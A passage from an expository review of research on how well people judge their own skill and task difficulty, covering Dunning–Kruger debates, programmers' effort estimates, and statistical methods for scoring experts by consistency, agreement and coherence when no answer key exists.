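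Kruger's explanation differs from Moore and Healy's in how people treat others when they compare themselves with them. Kruger argues that people give others too little weight, which *When good = better than average* calls the differential weighting explanation. Moore and Healy argue that people do consider others but know too little about them. They never asked their students for a direct comparison. Instead, they calculated overplacement from separate guesses about the student's own score and the other person's, and it still appeared, which neglect of others cannot explain. But the effects are usually larger when researchers ask for a direct comparison, and Moore and Healy concede that their theory cannot explain that, so both mechanisms may well be at work.

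### The hard–easy effect in confidence

Psychologists had already found a similar reversal in people's confidence about their own success, even when they weren't comparing themselves with others. In the hard–easy effect, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described in 1977, people are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Uncertainty alone can produce this effect, because a person who has little idea whether she will succeed will put her chances somewhere in the middle, which is too high if almost everyone fails and too low if almost everyone succeeds.

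Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, studied the effect in 410 people in Paris and Montreal, who solved anagrams at three levels of difficulty. Anyone who passed a level could take the winnings or risk part of them on the next level. On the first level, 87% succeeded, though on average people had estimated their chances at 77%. On the two harder levels, they were much too confident.

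People with low ability were the most overconfident on the harder levels. The researchers divided participants into thirds by how fast they solved anagrams in the first four rounds. The slowest third gave themselves a 45% chance of passing the middle level and a 34% chance of passing the top one, but only 4% and 1% passed. These pass rates exaggerate the gap because they count people who chose to stop as failures. Of the 137 people in the slowest third, about 55 attempted the middle level and 5 of them passed (9%), which is still far below 45%.

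Lévy-Garboua and colleagues argue that the Dunning–Kruger pattern follows from the hard–easy effect, because a task's difficulty depends on who is doing it. An anagram that is easy for a quick solver is hard for a slow one. If people are more overconfident on tasks that are hard for them, then on any one task the least able will be the most overconfident. The argument is sound, but it leaves open whether slow solvers are also worse than quick ones at judging their chances when both face tasks that are equally hard for them.

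The experiment also showed that people foresee difficulty poorly. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to a path with a steep jump in difficulty at the middle level, and the rest to a path with a gentler rise. Just before that level, those on the steep path put their chances of passing it at 60% and those on the gentler path at 56%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the steep path, 22 of 71 people passed, compared with 29 of 68 on the gentler one.

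### The reply from Ehrlinger's group

Ehrlinger and colleagues object that Burson's group chose tasks that were extreme and unfamiliar. Few people know how well others do at an obscure word game, so they have little except how hard it felt to judge their rank by. This is a reasonable objection, and the results may not extend to familiar tasks. Students who sit an exam have some idea of how they and their classmates usually do, and in Ehrlinger's exam and debating studies the weakest still overrated themselves.

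They also argue that the 1999 tests were not easy. On the card problems, for example, the bottom quarter got nearly everything wrong and still ranked themselves above the middle. But Burson's group's theory is about how hard a task seems, and the card problems seemed easier than they were, since the weakest students overestimated how many the average student had solved.

Burson's group can explain how a feeling of ease leads people to rank themselves highly, but not why the problems seemed easy to people who got nearly all of them wrong. Kruger and Dunning's answer is plausible here, since a student who misunderstands the rule sees nothing difficult about applying it. On tasks with hidden traps, lack of insight may be part of the reason.

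Ehrlinger and colleagues' remaining argument is that weak performers overestimate their scores as well as their ranks. They see this as evidence for the lack-of-insight explanation, but Moore and Healy's theory predicts it too. Suppose that every student in their exam study expected about 32.4 out of 40 beforehand, and gave that expectation a weight of 80% and an accurate impression of the exam 20%. The bottom quarter, who scored 22.2, and the top quarter, who scored 34.8, would then claim exactly the scores that they did claim:

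bottom quarter: 0.8 × 32.4 + 0.2 × 22.2 = 30.4

top quarter: 0.8 × 32.4 + 0.2 × 34.8 = 32.9

A straight line will fit any two averages, so the match does not prove that students reasoned this way. But it does show that the overestimated scores are not evidence against equal insight.

The results of Burson's group therefore refute the claim that the worst performers are always the worst judges of their own rank. They do not show that everyone has equal insight, because a shift in everyone's guesses could hide a modest difference between weak and strong performers. Studies that did not rely on rank, such as *Skill and self-knowledge* and the one by Jansen and colleagues, provide better evidence on that question.

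### Is confidence a sign of expertise on hard questions?

If difficulty distorts people's judgements of their rank, an observer might need another way to find experts. Grüning and Krueger (2022), in *Vox Peritorum*, propose that an expert answering a hard question is confident of her answer and knows that few others will share it. They reanalysed 6,270 judgements by 97 people, including 25 dermatologists who judged from pictures whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. The others judged whether statements about general knowledge or American state capitals were true. Everyone also rated their confidence from 50% to 100% and estimated how many other people would give each answer.

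Grüning and Krueger treated correct answers given by only a minority as the closest thing to expert judgements, and compared them with wrong answers given by only a minority. People were slightly surer of the correct answers (71% against 68%) and expected slightly fewer others to agree with them (52% against 55%). Both differences are small, and the two sets of answers come from different questions. The correct ones come from questions that most people got wrong, and the wrong ones from easier questions that most people got right. Grouping the same averages by type of question compares people who faced the same difficulty.

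| Questions | Sureness of those who were right | Sureness of those who were wrong | Agreement expected by those who were right | Agreement expected by those who were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people got wrong | 71% | 73% | 52% | 60% |
| Most people got right | 79% | 68% | 60% | 55% |

On the easy questions, which most people got right, those who were right were clearly more confident than those who were wrong. On the hard questions they were, if anything, slightly less confident, so confidence failed as a sign of expertise where an observer would need it. People who were right expected less agreement from others than people who were wrong did on the hard questions, but the reverse was true on the easy ones. Expected agreement therefore seems to indicate who suspects that they are in a minority, whether or not they are right.

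Because each question had only two possible answers, some people in the correct minority must have been guessing. Grüning and Krueger analysed judgements rather than people, so their results do not show whether the same individuals kept getting hard questions right. People who answered hard questions correctly still underestimated how difficult they were for others. On questions that fewer than 11% of people answered correctly, those who did expected 35% to be right, although this figure comes from only 14 judgements.

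## Do weaker performers rate the task as easier than it is?

Weak experts can underestimate the difficulty of their work in two ways. They can rate a task as easier than stronger experts rate it, or as easier than it is for them. The difference matters to an employer, who hears only the ratings, because a weak expert can badly overestimate her chances of success and still rate the task as harder than the other experts do.

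### Two specialists and one file

The Rasch model, which Jansen's group used for test questions, shows how people can misjudge their chances of success without misjudging the task's difficulty. Suppose a patient file has a difficulty of 0. A weak heart specialist with an ability of −1 gets such files right 27% of the time, and a strong one with an ability of +1 does so 73% of the time. Suppose also that when a researcher asks them for their chances, the weak specialist says 50% and the strong one says 70%.

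| | Weak specialist | Strong specialist |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of error | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of error she expects | 50% | 30% |
| Mistake about her own chance of error | 23 points too low | 3 points too high |

The weak specialist rates the file as harder than the strong one does, but she still underestimates how hard it is for her by 23 points. To rate it as easier than her colleague does, she would have to put her own chance of success above 70%, which is at least 43 points too high. The order of their ratings reverses only if their combined errors are larger than the real gap between their chances of success.

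On Kruger and Dunning's logic test, the weakest students overestimated themselves by so much that they claimed slightly higher scores than the strongest. On their grammar test, the claimed scores imply that the bottom quarter expected to get 36% of the questions wrong and the top quarter 16%. The weakest students therefore expected to find the grammar test more than twice as hard as the strongest did, but they were still much too optimistic.

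The lack-of-insight explanation does not predict a reversal either. With the error rates that best fit the grammar data from Jansen's group, a person who got 4 of 20 questions right would think she had got about 46% right, and a person who got 16 right would think she had got about 58% right. Someone who cannot tell her good answers from her bad ones has no reason to find a test easier than other people do. To find it easier, she has to miss something specific, such as a complication that only a skilled person would notice.

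A person's guess about her own chances is poor evidence of how she sees the task, because in the Rasch model only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the result. The weak specialist would guess 50% if she knew the file's difficulty was 0 but thought her ability was also 0. She would also guess 50% if she knew her ability was −1 but thought the file's difficulty was −1. A researcher can separate these cases by asking her how often a typical colleague, with an ability of 0, would get the file right. In the first case she would correctly say 50%. In the second she would say 73%, because she thinks the file is easier than it is.

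### Difficulty ratings from 7,000 test-takers

Jansen and colleagues collected ratings that could answer this question for grammar and logic. Before and after each test, every participant rated how difficult it was for themselves and for other people, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Average rating, out of 10 | Difficulty for oneself | Difficulty for others |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 5.57 | 6.16 |
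| Logic | 6.78 | 6.92 |

On average, people thought both tests were easier for them than for others, though the difference was slight on the logic test. They also correctly rated the logic test as harder than the grammar test, but they overestimated the gap. The average score was 0.7 questions lower in logic than in grammar, while the average estimated score was 1.6 questions lower.

These averages cover everyone who took the tests, so they cannot show whether the weakest people gave the lowest ratings. Jansen and colleagues based all the analyses in their paper on the scores that people estimated after the test. The anonymised data are public, so a researcher could plot both ratings against test scores. If weak performers think the test is easier than strong performers do, ratings of difficulty for oneself should rise with score. The ratings from before the test would be especially useful,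 because an expert who tells a client that a job is straightforward usually does so before starting it.

### Programmers estimating their own work

The most direct evidence about professionals comes from software development, where people regularly estimate how many hours a job will take. These estimates reflect how difficult they expect the job to be for them, and can be checked against the hours they actually spend. Two earlier comparisons gave opposite results. In one, seven offshoring companies built the same software, and the developers with the lowest estimate spent the least effort and delivered the best quality. In the other, which compared four Norwegian companies, the developers with the lowest estimate needed the most effort and delivered the worst quality.

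For *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*, Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019) recruited 104 professional Java developers from a company in Poland and another in Ukraine. They averaged 7.5 years' experience, and nearly all had estimated their own work before. Each developer estimated the time needed for nine tasks, in random order. Four were large, such as building a website or a database from a written specification. The other five were small changes or additions to existing code, which the developers then carried out.

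The researchers measured skill by performance on the five small tasks and divided the developers into quarters. Nobody built the large systems, and for each small task the researchers calculated skill from the other four, so they never used the same result to measure both skill and error.

| Skill quarter | Average estimate, large tasks | Average estimate, small tasks | Large estimate ÷ small estimate |
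|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 43 hours | 278 minutes | 9 |
| Second | 95 hours | 143 minutes | 40 |
| Third | 107 hours | 128 minutes | 50 |
| Highest | 66 hours | 112 minutes | 35 |

On the large tasks, the least skilled developers gave the lowest estimates, a reversal that hardly ever appeared in the students' claimed scores. It is more striking than a reversal in difficulty ratings would be, because skilled developers work faster and should need fewer hours. On the small tasks, the least skilled gave the highest estimates.

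### How far off were the estimates?

The database task is the best check on the large estimates because four companies had built the same system in 85 to 155 hours. The least skilled developers estimated 61 hours, less than any company had needed. The most skilled estimated 129 hours, and the two middle quarters estimated 225 and 177.

The results for the other large tasks are less clear. Six companies had built the website in 29 to 527 hours, and five of them took at least 84. The least skilled developers estimated 40 hours and the most skilled 58, so both groups were probably far too optimistic. For the remaining two systems, the researchers had only other developers' estimates for comparison. On one of these, the lowest and highest quarters estimated 45 and 46 hours, and the other developers' estimate was 40.

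On the large tasks, estimates were low in the bottom quarter, highest in the middle and lower again at the top, so there was no steady trend here either. The correlations between skill and estimate were between −0.01 and 0.15 on the four tasks, and none was statistically significant. The difference between the quarters was only just significant (p = 0.038).

Jørgensen and colleagues calculated the chance that a client who hired someone from the quarter of developers with the lowest estimates would get someone from the lowest skill quarter. On the four large tasks, the chances were 32%, 39%, 45% and 55%, an average of 43%, compared with 25% if the client chose at random. So a low estimate for a large job is a modest warning sign, but more often than not the person who gave it is not in the lowest skill quarter.

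On the small tasks, everybody's estimates were much too high. The clearest example is a change to a coffee machine program, which 96% of developers completed correctly. The least skilled estimated 293 minutes and took 16, so their estimate was about 18 times too high, while the most skilled estimated 98 minutes and took 10, which was about 10 times too high.

On harder small tasks, the least skilled developers may have been less pessimistic than they seem. They estimated that changing a program that controls a laser would take 152 minutes, and the few who succeeded took 14. But only 11% made the change correctly, compared with 59% of the most skilled, and nobody knows how long the other 89% would have needed. For them, 152 minutes could have been too low. The researchers did not ask developers how likely they were to succeed, so a developer could have given a long estimate without expecting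 to fail.

### Hidden difficulty and hidden simplicity

Jørgensen and colleagues explain both results by arguing that low skill mainly makes people uncertain about a task, and that uncertainty can push an estimate in either direction. A weak developer may overlook what makes a large system hard to build. With a small task, she may see hundreds of lines of unfamiliar code, not realise that she only has to change a few of them, and base her estimate on bigger jobs she has done. Uncertain people also tend to guess close to the average for the kind of task they think they are facing.

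The last column of the table supports this account. The least skilled developers thought the large tasks would take about 9 times as long as the small ones, and the other groups thought 35 to 50 times as long. The true ratio was in the hundreds, since the companies that built the website and the database mostly took 85 hours or more, while typical correct solutions to the small tasks took between 8 and 39 minutes. Every group underestimated this ratio, and the least skilled underestimated it by far the most. They were worse at telling big tasks from small ones, but they did not find tasks easier in general.

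So "it's straightforward" can be a good or a bad sign, depending on the task. The small task that best separated skilled from unskilled developers was writing tests for a program spread over 37 files, which looked complicated but took skilled developers about nine minutes. When Jørgensen and colleagues compared pairs of developers on this task, the one with the lower estimate was the more skilled 70% of the time. Likewise, a heart specialist who calls a thick file simple may have seen at once that most of it is irrelevant, but if she says the same of a thin file that contains a trap, she may have missed the trap.

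Five small tasks may not measure the skill needed to build a whole system, and the study cannot show that low skill caused the poor estimates. Knowing how long projects take may also depend on having seen many finished, and junior developers gave the lowest typical estimates on three of the four large tasks. But experience alone does not explain the difference between the two lowest skill quarters, which estimated 43 and 95 hours for the large tasks although developers in both typically had four years of experience. Two of the three researchers also have a financial interest in the company that owns the skill test, which gives them a reason to favour testing over other ways of choosing developers.

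### Students and instructors judging physics problems

If skill helps people tell hard tasks from easy ones, their difficulty ratings should match real failure rates more closely as they become more skilled. *Investigating the Perceived Difficulty of Introductory Physics Problems* (Gire and Rebello) compared 21 introductory physics students with 16 professors and teaching assistants. The students solved ten problems about motion and rated how difficult each was for them, from 1 to 5. The instructors rated how difficult the problems would be for a typical student on the course.

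Both groups mostly gave higher difficulty ratings to the problems that fewer students solved. The correlation between difficulty ratings and success had an absolute value of 0.89 for the instructors and 0.76 for the students. The instructors' correlation was stronger, as expected, but with only ten problems a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The students also tended to rate the problems as easier than the instructors did. The two groups' ratings differed significantly on four of the ten problems, and the students rated all four as easier. In a second study, 15 students and 14 instructors rated 16 problems about work and energy. Their ratings differed on six, and the students rated five of these as easier.

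The students' lower difficulty ratings may not show that less skilled people find tasks easier, because the students rated the problems for themselves and the instructors rated them for somebody else. Jansen and colleagues found that when the same people answer both questions, they rate a test as easier for themselves than for others. Ordinary optimism could therefore explain the students' lower ratings. Gire and Rebello also did not compare the weaker students with the stronger ones, which would have been a more direct test.

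The results suggest that the students judged difficulty by how familiar the problems seemed to them, since the two had a correlation of 0.95. In the study of work and energy, the instructors' ratings rose with the number of steps in the solution (correlation 0.84), but the students' ratings had no significant relationship with the number of steps (0.36). Familiarity is a reasonable guide when similar-looking problems have similar solutions, but it misleads people when a problem looks like an old one and needs a different method.

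Physics novices and experts pick out largely the same words when judging how hard a problem is. The experts judge difficulty more accurately because they can tell from those words which physical law applies. Novices more often rely on features that have little to do with physics, such as the length of the question. A weak specialist could likewise read every relevant line of a patient's file and still misjudge how hard the case is.

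### When skill makes a task look too easy

Skilled people can also underestimate difficulty, especially when they judge a task for someone less skilled. In *The curse of expertise*, Hinds (1999) asked experts, people with intermediate experience and novices to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. Those with more expertise made worse predictions. In a second study, Hinds controlled how much expertise people acquired and got the same result, which suggests that expertise itself caused the error. Techniques meant to reduce underestimation did not help those with more expertise. Hinds suggests that people with intermediate experience may be the best judges of how novices will do.

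Such an error can be large in the Rasch model. On the file with a difficulty of 0, a trainee with an ability of −2 would be right only 12% of the time. Suppose the strong specialist, who is right 73% of the time, guesses 50% for the trainee. She has allowed for a considerable difference in skill, but she still thinks the file is much easier for the trainee than it is.

Tullis and Feder (2022) had people study facts and predict how many novices would know them. Learning the facts made the predictions less accurate. Tullis and Feder conclude that people who have learned something lack good clues to what others know. Someone who has never heard of a fact can reasonably guess that many other people haven't either, but once she learns it, she loses this clue and gains nothing as useful. The results don't fit the more obvious explanation that experts rely too much on their own experience and assume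 that others know what they know. People already relied less on their own experience as they learned, and when the researchers reduced that reliance further, the predictions did not improve.

These results are consistent with Gire and Rebello's finding that instructors' ratings correlated closely with students' success, because a correlation measures only whether people put problems in the right order. If an instructor expects 90%, 80% and 70% of students to solve three problems, and 50%, 40% and 30% do, her estimates correlate perfectly with the results even though each is 40 percentage points too high. Skill may therefore help people see which tasks are harder while making it more difficult to judge how hard they are for beginners. In the data from Ehrlinger's group, the strongest students likewise tended to overestimate other people's scores.

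An employer should therefore ask who a task is easy for. A strong expert may be right that a job is easy for her, but her estimate will be wrong if a junior colleague does the work.

### How sure weak performers are of their estimates

People who underestimate a task's difficulty may still suspect that their estimate is unreliable. In *Unskilled but Aware*, Miller and Geraci (2011) asked students to predict their exam results and say how confident they were. Weaker students overestimated their results more than stronger students did, but were less confident in their predictions. Miller and Geraci take this as a sign that weak students are partly aware of how little they know about their own performance.

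Later evidence for this is mixed. Karaca, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester*, followed 110 students taking a psychology course online and 66 taking it in person. Immediately before each of four exams, the students predicted their grade and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. On the online course, the two lowest quarters were less confident than the third quarter, but the lowest quarter did not differ significantly from the highest. Confidence did not differ significantly between the quarters on the in-person course or in the two groups combined. The average ratings still differed in the direction that Miller and Geraci had found.

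The students' confidence also hardly changed during the semester, even among weak students who kept getting lower grades than they had predicted. Karaca and colleagues had expected confidence to fall if those students were writing down grades they hoped for but did not believe they would get. The stable confidence suggests that the students believed their predictions.

Miller and Geraci's result is compatible with the finding in *Unskilled and unaware* that the most overoptimistic low performers were also the surest of their estimates. Weak students may be less sure than strong students on average, while the most optimistic weak students are surer than other weak students. These optimists are the most worrying group for an employer, because neither their estimates nor their confidence shows that they are weak.

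An employer could learn a little about programmers' skill by asking how confident they are. The least skilled quarter rated the likely accuracy of their own estimates at 2.9 out of 5 on average, and the most skilled quarter rated theirs at 3.3. The correlation between this rating and skill was 0.29 across all nine tasks, but only 0.10 on the small ones. Skill was slightly more closely related to how well developers said they knew what to do on each task, which Jørgensen and colleagues asked them to rate from 1 for "no idea of what to do" to 6 for "know exactly what to do". The least skilled quarter averaged 3.8 and the most skilled 4.7, and the correlation with skill was 0.37. So the developers who gave the lowest estimates for the large tasks were also, on average, the least likely to say that they knew how to do the work.

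## Scoring experts by consistency when there is no answer key

Jørgensen and colleagues could tell skilled developers from unskilled ones because a program either works or fails. When there is no answer key, researchers have to score experts by their consistency, their agreement with colleagues or the coherence of their answers.

### Judging the same case twice

The most direct test gives an expert some cases twice. If *d* is the gap between her two judgements of a case, and *n* is the number of repeated cases, then

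inconsistency = √(sum of *d*² ÷ 2*n*)

The 2 is there because each gap contains the errors of two judgements. Suppose a heart specialist estimates the risk of heart failure for four patients, and a month later estimates it 10 points higher for each of them. The squared gaps add up to 400, and dividing by 2 × 4 gives 50, so her inconsistency is √50, or about 7 points.

Writing "50%" on every file would bring this figure down to zero, so *Empirical assessment of expertise* divides discrimination, or how well an expert tells cases apart, by inconsistency. This is the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau ratio:

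ratio = mean square between cases ÷ mean square within cases

The mean square within cases is the 50 from the example, before taking the square root. The mean square between cases is the variance of the expert's average judgements across cases, multiplied by the number of times she judged each case. Someone who wrote down random numbers would score about 1. Here are three hypothetical specialists who each judged four files twice.

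| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 | Between cases | Within cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa | 20, 30 | 40, 50 | 60, 70 | 80, 90 | 1,333 | 50 | 27 |
| Dietz | 45, 50 | 50, 45 | 50, 55 | 55, 50 | 17 | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| Engel | 20, 20 | 80, 80 | 20, 20 | 80, 80 | 2,400 | 0 | infinite |

Dietz is more consistent than Costa, but she hardly distinguishes one patient from another, so her ratio is little better than chance. Engel believes that swollen ankles always mean heart failure, so she writes 80 for every patient who has them and 20 for everyone else. Her rule is wrong, but no one can get a higher ratio.

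The ratio tracks skill to some extent on tasks that have right answers. When twelve experienced golfers putted at a target, researchers calculated the ratio from how far each ball rolled, without using the target's position. Ranking the golfers by this ratio gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Among twenty students doing mental arithmetic, the rank correlation was 0.46.

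Memory can spoil the test, because an expert who remembers writing 40% will probably write 40% again. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in descriptions of flying weather. The qualified pilots distinguished best between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent, and the three groups' ratios did not differ significantly. In a second study, they gave qualified pilots a different task designed to stop them relying on memory. The ratio was related to flight experience in this study but not in the first.

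Few studies repeat enough cases to score individuals precisely. With only five repeated cases, as in the study of general practitioners, a doctor's measured inconsistency could easily be from 0.4 to 1.6 times her true inconsistency, so two equally consistent doctors could get very different scores.

### Agreeing with colleagues

Measuring agreement requires no repeated cases, but experts can agree by luck. Suppose two specialists each decide which of 40 patients have heart failure. Each says yes for four patients, and they give the same answer for 34 of the 40, or 85%. That sounds impressive, but two people who each picked four patients at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, one of the many agreement measures that James (2026) reviews in *Counting on Consensus*, corrects for this:

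kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

With numerical judgements, a correlation ignores any constant difference between two specialists' estimates. The concordance coefficient takes it into account:

concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of A + variance of B + (average of A − average of B)²)

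If one specialist's estimates are always 20 points higher than another's, and both sets have a standard deviation of 20 points, this gives 800 / (400 + 400 + 400), or 0.67. The choice between the two measures depends on how a hospital uses the estimates. A constant difference doesn't matter if doctors only use the estimates to see the sickest patients first, but it does if they treat everyone with an estimate above 50%.

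Patterns of agreement can also indicate who knows most. In *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) asked 70 students to order items, such as American holidays by date and football teams by their final position in the coming season's table. Their statistical model treats each student's list as a noisy copy of an order that the whole group roughly shares, and estimates how noisy each copy is. The students with the least noisy lists count as the experts.

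Across eight tasks, the estimated noise correlated with students' true errors at between 0.40 and 0.95. Students' ratings of their own knowledge before each task never correlated with accuracy at more than 0.31, and their confidence ratings afterwards never at more than 0.61. On all eight tasks, an observer without the answers could have judged students' accuracy better by comparing their lists than by asking how much they knew. But the method assumes that the group is not systematically wrong. Lee and colleagues accept that it would probably fail if most people shared a false belief, or if several different orders were equally justified.

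### Checking whether answers fit together

A coherence test compares an answer with what the expert's other answers imply:

incoherence = stated value − implied value

In a basketball playoff, the first team to win four games wins the series. If an expert gives one team a 60% chance of winning each game, and one result does not affect the next, she has implied that the team has a 71% chance of winning the series. If she also puts its chance of winning the series at 60%, her answers are 11 percentage points apart, and an observer can know this before any game is played.

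Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, measured such gaps for writers, analysts and executives at the American sports network ESPN. The median gap was 5 points for these experts and 10 for readers of an ESPN blog. Months later, the researchers gave the experts the same problem in another form. The experts imagined drawing one marble from each of seven jars and estimated the chance that at least four would be black. In four of the five problems, the proportion of black marbles in each jar matched the chance the expert had given for a game in a real series.

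The experts were now twice as inconsistent on average, and those most coherent about basketball were only slightly more likely to be coherent about marbles. In the last problem, every jar held 95 black marbles out of 100. Most experts put the chance at 95%, when it is over 99.98%. Their coherence about basketball seems to have come from watching the game rather than from understanding probability. A coherence score therefore applies to one kind of question, and a low score may only mean that the researcher asked in an unfamiliar way.

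### Six researchers and fifteen research works

*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) applied these ideas to a question with no answer key. Six researchers from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, judged the value of 15 pieces of research. These ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's paper founding information theory. Using an app that showed two works at a time, the researchers estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. Sempere had hoped that the average answer could stand in for the truth, but the results made him doubt it.

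The researchers put the works in roughly the same order but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6. Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin judged one work to be twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. The first should then be worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as much as the fourth, but when he compared them directly, he said 33.

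Sempere called Leech "generally consistent" and said that Leech had been taking particular care. But two of the works differed in value by a factor of 10 in one set of Leech's answers and by a factor of 50,000 in another.

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, used the same data to give each researcher an inconsistency score. His model is

log(ratio) = value of *i* − value of *j* + error

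where *i* and *j* are the two works and the values are on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms turns a chain of multiplications into a chain of additions, so ordinary linear regression can find the set of values that fits all of a researcher's answers best. The standard deviation of the remaining errors, σ (sigma), is the score. It would be 0 for someone whose answers fitted together perfectly. A σ of 0.87 means that a typical answer is too high or too low by a factor of about 2.4. Moss also calculated the concordance between each pair of researchers.

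| | Inconsistency (σ) | Typical error, as a factor | Average concordance with the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | 0.86 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Misha Yagudin | 0.87 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Linch Zhang | 0.87 | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| Ozzie Gooen | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Fin Moorhouse | 1.04 | 2.8 | 0.51 |
| Gavin Leech | 2.22 | 9.2 | 0.68 |

The table reverses the impression the examples gave. Yagudin, who contradicted himself by a factor of 12, is among the most consistent, and Leech is by far the least. Yagudin's contradiction looks large because it adds up the errors of four answers. With a σ of 0.87, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.87 × √4 = 1.74. The gap between 400 and 33 is 2.5 on the same scale, which is fairly common for someone as consistent as he is.

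### How four answers changed the ranking

Leech's score depends on four extreme answers out of about three dozen. When Moss removed them, σ fell from 2.22 to 0.87, level with Yagudin and Zhang. Regression squares the errors, so those four answers accounted for about 87% of the total squared error. The data do not show whether Leech misread the questions, typed a zero too many or was really confused about those works, so it is unclear whether he is the worst of the six or as good as the best.

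The lower score makes Leech look better than he should, though, because dropping anyone's four worst answers would improve their score, and Moss did this only for Leech. If errors follow a bell curve, dropping them would lower σ by roughly a fifth. Moss suggests using a robust regression instead, which gives less weight to extreme answers from everyone.

The other five scores are too close to rank. If the other experts answered about as many questions as Leech did, chance could move each score by about 15% in either direction, which is enough to explain most of the difference between 0.86 and 1.04.

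The scale that a researcher uses also affects σ. Someone who thinks in factors of 10,000 will make larger errors than someone equally careful who thinks in factors of 10. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau ratio deals with this by dividing discrimination by inconsistency. A rough equivalent here is the range of a researcher's values divided by σ. With Sempere's ranges, this ratio is about 13 for Leech, with all his answers included, and 11 for Moorhouse. Moss's own estimates give Leech a narrower range and a ratio of about 9, so the comparison is loose, but Leech no longer looks like an outlier.

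Leech took care to be consistent, but Moss advises raters not to strive for consistency, because someone who works out each new answer from earlier ones will score better without knowing any more. The answers are then no longer independent measurements of what the person thinks, and an early mistake can spread to later ones. Sempere's app also chose its questions so that nobody could rate A above B, B above C and C above A, which means no score based on these data could detect that kind of inconsistency.

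### Why a consistent expert can still be wrong

The lens model, a standard way to analyse human judgement, shows how consistency and accuracy are related. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used it to study psychologists who assess job candidates. Leaving out a term for knowledge that the expert's usual rule does not capture, which earlier research found to be small, the equation is

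accuracy = *G* × *R*e × *R*s

*G* is how closely the expert's rule for combining information matches the best rule, *R*e is how predictable the outcome is from that information, and *R*s is how consistently she applies her rule. Accuracy is the correlation between her judgements and the outcome.

Suppose a specialist's rule is good (*G* = 0.9), the outcome is moderately predictable (*R*e = 0.6) and her consistency is 0.7. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.54. But if her rule has nothing to do with the outcome, *G* is 0, and so is her accuracy, however consistent she is. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars. Consistency therefore limits how accurate an expert can be, but does not guarantee accuracy.

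Yu and Kuncel tested how useful consistency is on its own, using records of 847 candidates for management jobs. Each candidate had scores for seven qualities, such as leadership and motivation, and an overall rating from a psychologist. Supervisors later rated how well the candidates did the job. Yu and Kuncel replaced the psychologist's overall rating with a randomly weighted sum of the seven scores, and repeated this 10,000 times.

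When they used one set of random weights for every candidate, the sum reliably predicted job performance better than the psychologists did. When they drew new weights for each candidate, the sum did about as well as the psychologists in two of the three sets of records. In those two sets, the psychologists were about as accurate as if they had changed their minds at random for each candidate about which qualities mattered.

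However, the random weights had the advantage of being applied to scores from the assessments, so the experiment compared ways of combining information, not of gathering it. The weights were also all positive, so a better score on any quality always counted in a candidate's favour, which can help even a crude rule do well.

### When agreement is a good sign

Like consistency, agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because experts often learn from the same teachers and read the same research. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels of at least ten experts each, who had estimated quantities in their own fields. The experts gave a best guess and a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Cooke knew the true values of 586 of these quantities, so he could test whether agreement went with accuracy.

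Cooke found that it did not predict how well a panel performed. Panels whose best guesses tended to fall on the same side of the truth had less accurate ranges but smaller percentage errors. He then tested whether individual experts were more accurate when their ranges included and missed the same true values as those of their colleagues on the panel. In some panels they were much more accurate, in others much less accurate, and the average correlation was only −0.08.

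The experts who agreed most with the others tended to be the better ones in accurate panels and the worse ones in inaccurate panels. So closeness to the consensus is a good sign only if the consensus is right, which an observer can't know without an answer key. Cooke's measures of agreement also use the true values, because they record whether experts erred together. Simple agreement between estimates might behave differently, but there is no obvious reason why it would be a better guide.

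Cooke's data also show how far experts share errors. The position of the true value within one expert's range of estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with its position within a colleague's range. If ten experts' errors are equally large and correlate at 0.39, averaging their estimates removes only about as much error as averaging those of two independent experts. Ten specialists who agree about a patient may therefore provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

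### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Some questions, such as whether people have free will, will never have an answer key, so Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had people rate arguments instead of conclusions in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. To test how well language models judge arguments, they collected short texts that defend a position and critiques of those texts. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central its target was to the position, how strongly it refuted that target, and its overall quality.

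To measure agreement, four to six raters separately scored a sample of 52 critiques, then discussed their scores for seven to eight hours. Each rater's distance from the group's final average, measured on a weighted combination of the scales, was between 0.08 and 0.13 before the discussion and between 0.06 and 0.07 afterwards. On one critique, raters who disagreed about whether the conclusion was true still agreed closely about how strong the argument was. This supports the idea that experts can agree on something even when the main question is unresolved.

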